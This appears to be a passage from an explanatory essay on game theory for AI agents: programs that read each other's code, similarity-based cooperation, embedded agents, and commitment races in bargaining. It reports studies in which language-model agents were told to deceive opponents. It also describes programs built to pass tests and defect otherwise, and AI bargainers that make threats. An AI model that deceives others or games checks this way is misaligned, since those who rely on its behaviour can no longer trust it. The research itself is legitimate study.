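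If all the programs can read the same list of random numbers, this method comes very close to matching Tennenholtz's folk theorem. It can support any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than they could secure alone, including payoffs for which the players must coordinate their random choices. Without a shared list, simulation cannot support all of these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can take 14, unless both others hire a lawyer, who enforces an equal split of 9 each.

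Suppose one pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the other two programs detects this in at most three-quarters of its simulations. Because their random numbers are independent, they both hire the lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and the defector averages 10.75. The other possible punishment, defecting in return, still leaves him with more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program relying only on simulation can solve this problem without shared random numbers. The problem doesn't arise in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here.

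Even with two players, one test may not be enough. In another of their examples, Ann has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and Bob can keep it all or return $4. Suppose that Bob's program ignores Ann's, while hers runs his once and sends the money if that run returns $4. If his program always returns $4, he gets $2. If it keeps everything a quarter of the time, Ann's program sends the money 75% of the time and he averages $3 when it does, so he gets $2.25 on average. But if her program runs his twice and sends the money only if both runs return $4, it sends the money 56% of the time and his average falls to $1.69, which is less than the $2 he would get by always returning $4.

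### A machine-checked answer about two proof-searching programs

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. CupodBot does the reverse: it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CupodBot defects against a copy of itself, even though it looks more generous than FairBot. The argument that two FairBots cooperate also works with the two actions swapped, so each CupodBot finds a proof that the other defects.

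In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed the result of FairBot against CupodBot as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves it for one proof system, in which the names of the two actions are interchangeable. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot's code into CupodBot's, and the statement FairBot tries to prove into the one CupodBot tries to prove. So either both proof searches succeed or both fail.

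If both proof searches succeeded, FairBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. That is impossible if the proof system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every limit on proof length.

The table gives the payoff to the author of the program in each row, based on the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues prove for large enough limits.

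| | Always cooperate | Always defect | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Duclaux and colleagues wrote out their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Language models produced most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Lean checks every step no matter who wrote it, so this doesn't make the proofs less reliable, but people still have to make sure that the definitions mean what they should.

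Some outcomes remain unsettled. If a program cooperates only because its own search for a proof has failed, an opponent must prove that the search fails before it can prove that the program cooperates. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same length limit. A length-limited version of PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with itself only if the proof fits. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that such proofs don't fit, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

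### Which programs survive

They then study a game with eight programs: the four in the table, a one-shot version of tit-for-tat and three others. This tit-for-tat treats each opponent as that opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. Ann and Bob may choose among the eight at random, and the researchers find 21 basic equilibria, from which one can construct all the rest. These 21 fall into three groups. In one group, both programs always cooperate and each player gets a payoff of 2. In another, both always defect and each player gets 0. The third group is a single equilibrium in which both programs cooperate 61% of the time and each player averages 1.5.

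In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. Players can still cooperate fully when one of them often submits the unconditional cooperator. If Bob submits it with probability 2/3 and FairBot with probability 1/3, Ann would get 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise by defecting. That averages 2, so she gains nothing by defecting. Tit-for-tat can only partly replace FairBot, because one of the other programs exploits it.

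A cooperative equilibrium can exist without players ever reaching it, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with a random mixture of the eight programs. A program became more common whenever it earned more than the average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. FairBot survived in every one, usually alongside tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator.

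This result is fairly stable, but it depends on which programs are in the game. With two added programs that each cooperate with every program except one, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of the new programs defects against FairBot but cooperates with unconditional defectors, which helps the defectors. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about proof lengths, the figure was 95.9%. In both cases, some populations were still stuck in defection after very long simulations.

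### Programs that receive only a belief

So far, each program has seen the other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that instead receive a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. The belief depends on the opponent's actual program but may not identify it.

They adapt FairBot and the other programs with a threshold rule. For each possible opponent, the program works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a number the researchers call the program's caution. Suppose α is 0.8 and the adapted FairBot believes that its opponent is FairBot with probability 0.5, the unconditional cooperator with probability 0.35 and the unconditional defector with probability 0.15. FairBot would cooperate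 with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.85, so the adapted version cooperates. Unlike the original, it can lose by cooperating, because its opponent may be the defector.

For cooperation to be an equilibrium, the belief has to reveal something about what the other program will do. Suppose that whatever program Ann submits, she could replace it with one that looks the same to Bob's program but plays any action she likes, and that Bob could do the same. Duclaux and colleagues call these replacements undetectable deviations. They prove that if both players have them and don't randomize between programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only one is mutual defection.

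To prove this, suppose there were an equilibrium in which Ann's program cooperated. She could replace it with a lookalike that defects. Bob's program would receive the same belief and so act the same way, and Ann would gain 1. Even detailed information doesn't help Bob if it fails to rule out such a lookalike. For example, if he tests Ann's program on a list of inputs, she can submit one that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. His tests can deter her only if her program can't distinguish the tests from the real game.

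To study the cases in between, the researchers varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. It ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table shows how much transparency full cooperation required in one set of experiments, where programs that act alike were hard to tell apart.

| Caution α | Lowest transparency that allows full cooperation |
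|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they keep cycling. In a second set of experiments, where programs with similar code were hard to tell apart, the threshold again rose with caution, from 0.07 at a caution of 0.5 to 1 at a caution of 1.

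More caution requires more transparency because a vague belief always assigns some probability to programs that one shouldn't cooperate with. A program that requires certainty will defect even against a cooperative opponent unless it can identify that opponent exactly. Caution thus protects Ann from exploitation, but she also loses the cooperation of programs that she can't fully identify.

These thresholds come from calculations with eight programs and two kinds of signal, not from a theorem. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more information can ever support less cooperation, since it also changes the inputs that programs respond to. Under the opposite assumption about proof lengths, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

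### Language models that write the programs

In most of this work, people wrote the programs, or at least specified what they should do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them instead. They first tested whether models can read such programs by asking them whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public collection, would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88% correctly when the researchers had removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code.

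These scores show that the models followed the logic of the code and didn't just recognize names like "tit-for-tat", though they may have seen many of the strategies in training. The question is also easier than the one players face in a program game. An unconditional cooperator doesn't react to anything, so the models never had to predict a program whose behaviour depends on reading theirs.

In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a new program for each of ten stages. In each stage, the two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before writing the next program, each agent could look at the other's previous program and the results so far. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

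All three kinds generally did best against the honest agents. The payoff-maximizing and deceptive agents exploited the honest ones to some extent, but the deceptive agents gained no large advantage. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations of the three kinds, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the payoff-maximizing agents, which had no instructions about deception, took over the population.

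The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves and don't need the other program's code. The agents writing the programs still responded to each other, since a second model judged that only about 10% of later programs bore no relation to the opponent's previous one. But the code was now read mainly by the agents, which have access to the opponent's previous program, rather than by their programs, which can read the current one.

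The experiment is better evidence about cooperation in repeated games than about program equilibrium, because over ten rounds an agent can reward cooperation without a proof or a simulation. A single-round game would remove this option and test whether a model can write a program like FairBot or Oesterheld's, and whether it cooperates with an opponent that has written one. This part of the study also used only one model, and coding models have improved considerably since.

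### Why program equilibria are hard to use

Few real agents can be inspected in the way the theory requires. Cooper and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically, come close, and so might institutions with public rules. People and companies usually don't come close. Even if Bob receives Ann's code, he has to trust that she will run it. If she can swap it unnoticed, she has an undetectable deviation, and cooperation breaks down for the reason given above.

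Programs don't need full access to each other's code to cooperate. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, fairly cautious programs could cooperate when about half of the uncertainty was gone. Other researchers have studied programs that learn only how similar the opponent is to themselves.

Proofs are also hard to find in practice. Duclaux and colleagues describe FairBot's search as finite but impractical, and they established how their programs would play by proving theorems about them rather than by running them. Cooper and colleagues note that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Simulation is more practical because Bob only has to run Ann's program, not understand it. But a single run may still take a lot of computation, and Bob needs an exact copy of the program and of the input it will receive in the real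 game.

Even if reading and proving took no effort, there would be a more basic difficulty: two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, at every level of transparency. Ann therefore has a reason to submit FairBot only if she thinks Bob might submit a program that will cooperate with it. If Bob's program defects, she loses nothing by trying, because FairBot gets 0, just as defecting would. This makes FairBot a much safer way to attempt cooperation than cooperating unconditionally, and probably helps explain why the simulated populations did so well.

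FairBot's advantage is smaller when the players disagree about which cooperative outcome they want. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, there is also an equilibrium with the same unequal split as in the repeated game, 2.5 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob, in which her program cooperates only half the time. But Bob can write a program that cooperates only if he gets the larger share. If each player submits a program that favors themselves in this way, both programs defect and both players get 0, unless Ann and Bob have also given the programs a way to renegotiate.

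## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy or a similar agent

Suppose Ann can't read Bob's code and knows only that he reasons much as she does. They play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. She thinks he will make the same choice as her with probability r, whichever she chooses. If she cooperates, she gets 2 when his choice matches hers and −1 when it doesn't, so she expects 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1. If she defects, she gets 0 when his choice matches hers and 3 when it doesn't, so she expects 3 − 3r. Cooperating looks better when r is above 2/3.

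| Chance r that Bob matches Ann | Ann expects from cooperating | Ann expects from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

By this calculation, defecting isn't always better, because the chance that Bob cooperates is r if she cooperates and 1 − r if she defects. More generally, Bob's cooperation raises her payoff by 3 and her own lowers it by 1, so cooperating looks better if the chance that he cooperates is higher by more than 1/3 when she does. But her choice doesn't affect his, and philosophers disagree about whether she should take this correlation into account.

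### Is a matching choice a reason to cooperate?

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a rational player should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the other player is also rational, and called this reasoning superrationality. If a problem is the same for everyone and has one rational answer, all rational players will find it. The two players will therefore both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. Hofstadter tried a many-player version on twenty friends, and fourteen defected.

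Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed defends, generalizes this reasoning. Under this theory, an agent should choose the action it would most like to learn it had taken. The best argument for the theory is that two copies who reason this way get 2 each, while two copies who ignore the connection between their choices get 0 each, and everyone can see this in advance.

According to causal decision theory, only the effects of an action count. In 1979 David Lewis, one of its defenders, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had introduced to philosophers ten years earlier. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take just a closed box or also take a small prize beside it. A predictor has put a large prize in the box only if it foresaw that the player would leave the small one. Lewis would take both, because leaving the small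 prize can't change what is in the box. In the same way, Ann's defection earns her 1 more whatever Bob does. The evidential players get 2 because their opponents cooperate, and each would have got 3 by defecting.

Causal theorists also object that evidential reasoning confuses causing a good outcome with producing a sign of one. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be a sign of not having the gene, but it wouldn't protect anyone. Evidential theorists can reply that smokers who notice their taste for smoking already have the evidence, so their decision adds nothing to it. This reply doesn't remove the connection between copies, because Ann may know all her desires and still not know what she and Bob will conclude until she has finished reasoning.

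The disagreement is therefore about which alternatives Ann should compare. The causal theorist holds Bob's choice fixed and varies Ann's. If the two are exact copies, this means imagining them choosing differently, which can't happen. But if Ann's reasoning is deterministic, any choice other than the one she will make is also impossible, and she still has to compare her options.

For agents who are merely similar, the evidential argument also depends on a demanding belief, that r is high whether Ann cooperates or defects. If nearly everyone who reasons like Ann defects, her cooperating suggests that she is unusual and gives little evidence about Bob's choice. Even among Hofstadter's friends, if one cooperated, the chance that any particular other friend also did was only 5 in 19.

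### One number that measures similarity

The dispute matters less to someone designing a program. A designer who knows that the opponent will run a copy should make the program cooperate, since the design causes both choices. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) extends the designer's point of view to programs that are similar but not identical.

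In one model, Ann and Bob each submit a policy. Each policy receives one number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, and then chooses an action. In the simplest case, a policy consists of a threshold, and it cooperates if the number is no higher than the threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, with a separate error for each player.

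If both thresholds are 1, the distance is 0 and both policies always cooperate. Suppose Ann lowers hers to 0.8, which makes the distance 0.2. Her policy now cooperates if its error is at most 0.6, and Bob's if its error is at most 0.8. She gains 0.4 by cooperating only 60% of the time, but loses 0.6 because Bob cooperates only 80% of the time. Her payoff falls from 2 to 1.8. Raising her threshold doesn't help either, since it also makes the policies less alike. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though each policy's only input is a rough number. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit the same threshold between 0 and 1, though they cooperate less at lower thresholds. If both thresholds are 0 or below, both policies always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

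Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with the right measure of difference, a single number can support every cooperative outcome that programs can reach by reading each other's full code. Some of these outcomes give the players unequal payoffs, but they require strange measures, such as one that rates two copies as different and two unlike policies as the same. They also give conditions under which payoffs must be equal in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. The measure must treat the players alike and be lowest for copies, and a player who wants to look as different as possible must be free to take any action. The result covers symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann were getting less than Bob, she could do better by submitting a copy of his policy. Players who rely on similarity can thus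 avoid the disagreement over how to divide the gains that could make two programs defect.

To test whether neural networks can learn such policies, the researchers made cooperation hard to learn. Each action was a mathematical function, and the closer it came to a target function, the more the network cooperated. Full mutual defection gave each player −5 and full mutual cooperation gave each −1. Two networks then took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. Of these runs, 26 settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

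Two random networks gain nothing by starting to cooperate, because a policy of cooperating with similar opponents benefits a network only if its opponent has such a policy too. The first stage of training got the networks cooperating almost fully, but they cooperated somewhat less once they began adjusting to each other. These runs are therefore better evidence that similarity-based cooperation can survive selfish adjustment than that networks would learn it without that first stage.

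### Learning about an opponent who is also learning

Players rarely have a trustworthy measure of how similar they are, so Ann usually has to learn about Bob by watching him while he learns about her. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 theorem about this situation.

In the theorem, players repeat a game, see all moves and know their own payoffs. Each starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Under these conditions, the players' predictions eventually become almost exactly right, and they come to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

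The grain can be tiny. Suppose Bob's strategy never randomizes, and Ann gives it a probability of one in a million. Each time he makes a move she thought at most 50% likely, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability she gives his strategy. This can happen at most 19 times, because a twentieth doubling would take the probability above 1.

Ann learns what Bob does, but not necessarily what he would have done if she had acted differently. The players may therefore reach only a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything they see but may be wrong about what they don't see. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in repeated games where players know their own payoffs and see every move, some Nash equilibrium produces the same play. If players have to learn their payoffs from experience or can't see every move, there may be no such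 equilibrium. For example, a player who wrongly believes that any change would be disastrous may never try one, and so never discover the mistake.

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because Bob's strategy depends on his beliefs about Ann. If she adds his strategy to her list of possible strategies, her best response may change. He then has to add her new strategy to his list, which may change his best response, and so on.

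John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this is a serious obstacle in many repeated games. In a repeated coin game, for example, Ann wins if the two coins match and Bob wins if they differ. If Ann's best response to her beliefs is a definite rule, Bob could work out what she will show each time and show the opposite, so that he always wins. If she had considered his rule possible, she would have learned to predict him and started winning, but his rule always beats hers. So his rule can't be on the list of rules she considers possible, although it is a simple variation on her own. If both players have the same list, and it includes such variations on every rule it contains, then Ann's own rule can't be on it either, and Bob's beliefs about her lack a grain of truth.

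In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein found a way around the obstacle. They used a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about whether the probability of a program producing a given output is above or below some value, even if that program consults the oracle too. The oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals that value. This gives the coin game a consistent solution in which each player shows heads half the time and neither can exploit the other. With such an oracle, one list can contain every computable strategy as well as the best responses of players who use the list. No computer can be a reflective oracle, but a program that keeps revising its guesses forever can approach the answers of some reflective oracles.

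Leike and colleagues treated each player's choices as separate from the world the player was learning about. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues extended the solution to agents that also predict their own actions. Meulemans and colleagues extended it to agents that predict themselves and everything else together. They also constructed a predictor, as an alternative to the oracle, that can consider programs that use that same predictor.

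### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues call these agents embedded. An embedded agent considers many possible "universes", each of which specifies how every player, including the agent itself, will act. It treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in, so it chooses as evidential decision theory recommends. In repeated games, the players choose independently within each universe, so any connection between their choices comes from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

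The following example adapts one of theirs to the payoffs used here. Ann and Bob are identical embedded agents but don't know it. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to reward or punish the other. At first, each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is an exact copy and a 90% chance that the other uses some unrelated strategy. Ann's cooperation would therefore raise the chance that Bob cooperates by only 10 percentage points. This is less than a third, so she defects, and Bob defects for the same reason.

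The players' matching choices are evidence that they are copies. For example, a copy might be certain to match in each of the first few rounds, while an unrelated opponent would have defected with probability 1/2 in each.

| Round | Chance that the other is a copy | What both do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 2 | 18% | Defect |
| 3 | 31% | Defect |
| 4 | 47% | Cooperate |

After three rounds of mutual defection, each is confident enough to cooperate, and each further match makes them more confident.

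If a fifth of unrelated opponents would keep defecting forever against a defector, Ann and Bob will start cooperating only if they initially think the chance of facing a copy is above 1/11, or about 9%. Otherwise they defect forever, and their predictions become just as accurate as they would if they cooperated.

Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high initial belief that the opponent is a copy, because simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. The description of a universe with two copies is about half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a prior favouring short descriptions always creates some connection between an agent's policy and its surroundings. But the connection could be too weak to make cooperation worthwhile, and Ann may have better evidence about a particular opponent than the length of a description.

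The agents in the example approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its choice reveals about the others, and those beliefs correctly predict the play that occurs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and don't rule out any course of play.

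The concept also applies to a single round between twins. Suppose Ann believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − e and that both will defect with probability e. She is then sure that Bob will do whatever she does, so she expects 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Her beliefs about Bob's choice given her own stay the same as e shrinks to zero, and in the limit she is certain that both will cooperate. Both do, so nothing contradicts her, and her belief that Bob would have defected if she had is never tested.

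Untested beliefs can support many other outcomes. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, including mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players have to learn their payoffs from experience, any deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs about what would happen if the players acted differently. A stricter concept, embedded equilibrium, requires the players to share one account of how their choices are connected, but someone has to supply that account. The predictions therefore depend heavily on the agents' initial beliefs.

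We can't tell from cooperation alone whether an agent reasoned evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary learner that suspects that its environment copies its moves. Against a copy of itself, this learner can learn to cooperate, as an embedded agent can, though it wrongly believes that its moves cause the copy's moves.

### Cooperation through inferring the partner's strategy

Learning agents can also come to cooperate without believing that they are alike. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a random memory-one strategy, the kind that Press and Dyson used for extortion. The network had to work out from the moves alone what sort of opponent it faced.

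Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, and the networks learned to cooperate with each other under both. One method used a model that predicts the network's own actions along with everything else, much like an embedded agent. The other was a standard method without such a model, so the networks didn't need to predict their own actions to learn to cooperate.

Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead. In one, the researchers told each network whether it faced another learner or which memory-one strategy it faced. In the other, the networks trained only against another learner. To find out why varied and unidentified opponents helped, the researchers reproduced the process in stages:

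1. They trained a network only against memory-one strategies. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to a best response.
2. They kept this network fixed and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, drawing the first into cooperating while taking the larger share.
3. They trained two extortionate networks against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and further training strengthened this until both were largely cooperating.

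Two players with fixed extortion strategies get stuck in mutual defection, but these networks still adapt to their opponents, so each gives way to the other's pressure. This also suggests why identifying the opponents in advance was harmful. A network given its opponent's identity doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the opponent has no adaptation to shape.

The staged experiments support each step, and training with mixed opponents produces the outcome that the steps lead to. The staged experiments are less direct evidence that mixed training goes through the same steps. The networks were small, and the game had only two actions. The game also had a fixed length, so a player who reasoned backward from round 100 could still have defected throughout.

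### Language models told that they are playing themselves

Two copies of a language model are close to the twins in the thought experiment. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, studied how models behave when told they are playing against themselves. Two models played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each received 10 points a round and chose how many to contribute. Every point contributed returned 0.8 to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2. By evidential reasoning, contributing is still worthwhile if each extra point a player contributes predicts more than an extra quarter of a point from the partner, so facing a copy should favour contributing.

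GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. The prompt either described the opponent as another AI agent or falsely gave the model's own name as the opponent's. It could also tell the model to prioritize collective welfare or its own payoff. Each combination had 100 games. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt gave the model's own name, in games where both players had the same goal.

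| Model | Collective goal: study 1, study 2 | No goal: study 1, study 2 | Selfish goal: study 1, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25, −0.47 | +0.51, +0.30 | +2.98, +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44, −0.26 | +0.47, +0.18 | +3.25, +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10, +0.35 | +0.19, −0.17 | +1.96, −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83, −0.08 | +0.11, −0.40 | +2.64, −0.63 |

In the first study, models with a selfish goal contributed two to three points more when told they were playing against themselves, while models with a collective goal contributed less. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for the models' reasoning and no longer repeated the opponent's name every round. Most of the differences became much smaller, and several changed direction. In each study, only five or six of the nine combinations of goals showed statistically significant differences.

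Believing they faced a copy could explain why the selfish models became more generous, but not why the others became less generous. Some of the effect may come from the wording, because when the prompt included a goal, the goal came before the description of the opponent in one condition and after it in the other. In the first study's games without goals, only the name changed, and contributions moved by about half a point at most. The phrase "AI models like you" also had only a small effect in the guessing game.

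The models may not have understood the prompt as intended, either. GPT-4o's prompt, for example, included the sentence "You will play a game with GPT-4o", so the model had to recognize the name as its own and infer that its opponent would think as it did. The models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were playing against themselves.

In a third study, four real copies of one model played together with identical instructions, for 50 games per condition. With a collective goal, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when the prompt identified the other players as Claude Sonnet 4. With a selfish goal, Qwen3 also contributed more when the other players were identified as the same model, while Llama 4 Maverick contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Seven of the twelve comparisons were significant. These games also lasted 20 rounds, so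 a model could have contributed to encourage the others to contribute in later rounds, even if it did not expect its copies to choose as it did.

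## Two bargainers that can bind themselves: when it pays not to look

Programs that read each other's code can secure cooperation when both players want the same agreement, but they help less when the players need an agreement and want different ones. The Scheduling Game in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) is a simple case. Ann and Bob each have an AI assistant that picks one of three slots for a meeting, and they meet only if both assistants pick the same slot.

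| | Bob's picks Slot 1 | Bob's picks Slot 2 | Bob's picks Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's picks Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann's picks Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann's picks Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a program game in which Ann and Bob submit their programs at the same time and can't change them afterwards.

### Betting that the other side will yield

Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will submit one of two programs. One is a flat demand, "always Slot 2". The other, a yielding program, picks Slot 1 if Ann's code is exactly "always Slot 1", and otherwise picks Slot 2. Bob has good reason to submit the yielding program, because it gets him 3 if Ann gives way and 1 if she makes a flat demand.

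Let q be the probability that Ann gives to the yielding program. If she submits "always Slot 1", she gets 3 against the yielding program and 0 against the flat demand, so she expects 3q. If she submits "always Slot 2", she gets 1 for certain. Demanding Slot 1 is therefore better when q is above 1/3. No program can get her both 3 against the yielding program and 1 against the flat demand, because the yielding program yields only to the exact text of "always Slot 1", and a program with that text always chooses Slot 1.

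Bob faces the same choice with the roles swapped. If each thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that the other will yield, both submit flat demands and both get 0. Each has made a best response to their own beliefs, so this is a subjective equilibrium. Ann and Bob play only once, so they can't correct their predictions over many rounds as the learners in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem could.

The assistants also miss each other if both put the chance below 1/3, because Ann's then picks Slot 2 and Bob's picks Slot 1. With beliefs of this kind, they meet only if one demands and the other gives way.

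### Three ways to avoid the clash

Ann could look at Bob's program before submitting hers. She would get 3 if his was the yielding program and 1 if it was the flat demand, or 1 + 2q on average, which is better than either 3q or 1. In an ordinary decision, free information like this never hurts. But suppose the programs sit on a server that logs who has read them. Bob can then add a clause that picks Slot 2 if Ann has read his program. She would see the clause and give way, so he would get 3.

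Suppose looking lowers the chance that Bob's program yields, from q to s. Ann's expected payoff is then 1 + 2s if she looks and 3q if she demands blindly. When q is 80%, she should refuse to look unless s is at least 70%. This is an example of strategic ignorance, in which Ann gains from not knowing something because Bob's program would respond differently if she knew it. If Bob could not detect or predict whether she looked, she would lose nothing by looking.

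Ann could instead write a program that demands Slot 1 but switches to Slot 2 if Bob's program won't yield. This avoids a clash with a flat demand, but Bob then learns that he can get Slot 2 by insisting on it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) explains that an AI system may keep an unconditional demand because it expects others to exploit any willingness to back down. Bob's yielding program already exploits that willingness. It yields only to the exact flat demand, so Ann's more flexible program gets 1 against it instead of 3.

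The third possibility is that Ann and Bob reason so similarly that each can treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. Sharing a decision theory is not enough. Even very capable agents may start from different beliefs or take different shortcuts when their computing time is limited, as Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024). In the Scheduling Game, even two perfect copies would clash if both followed the rule "demand your own favourite slot". They would need a rule such as tossing a shared coin to choose between Slots 1 and 2, which gives each of them 2 on average. Each would also have to be confident that the other had settled on the same rule.

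### Why one can't assume an equilibrium

Much of bargaining theory assumes that rational players reach a Nash equilibrium. The Scheduling Game has several, including one in which Ann submits her flat demand and Bob submits the yielding program. The players would avoid the clash in any equilibrium that ends in a meeting, but it is unclear how they would come to know each other's programs well enough to reach one.

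Past behaviour gives them some evidence. But Bob chose his earlier programs for other opponents, perhaps at lower stakes, and he may have since changed his mind about how people bargain. Ann has to decide how far those choices apply to a new negotiation, and reasonable people could disagree about that. She could also imagine herself in Bob's place, but this works only if he has a single rational choice or happens to think as she does. People often fail to play an equilibrium even in much simpler games, as they did in the guessing game.

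Agents that can bind themselves have a further reason to stay uncertain. Ann may refuse to collect the information she needs to respond correctly to Bob's program, because collecting it could leave her in an equilibrium that is worse for her. This seems to me a strong reason not to assume that players will reach equilibrium in a single high-stakes negotiation. It does not show that clashes would be common, since that depends on what the players believe.

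### Commitment races

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the ability to back down. The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, applies this to AI systems that choose only by expected consequences. He calls such agents bullies, because they make threats whenever threats pay off, and cowards, because they give in whenever giving in pays off. Such an agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, because it may learn of a demand that it will then have to accept. When each agent committed matters less than what it knew at the time. Kokotajlo compares the situation to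 the centipede game, because the agents would all gain from thinking longer, but each gains from moving a little earlier than the rest.

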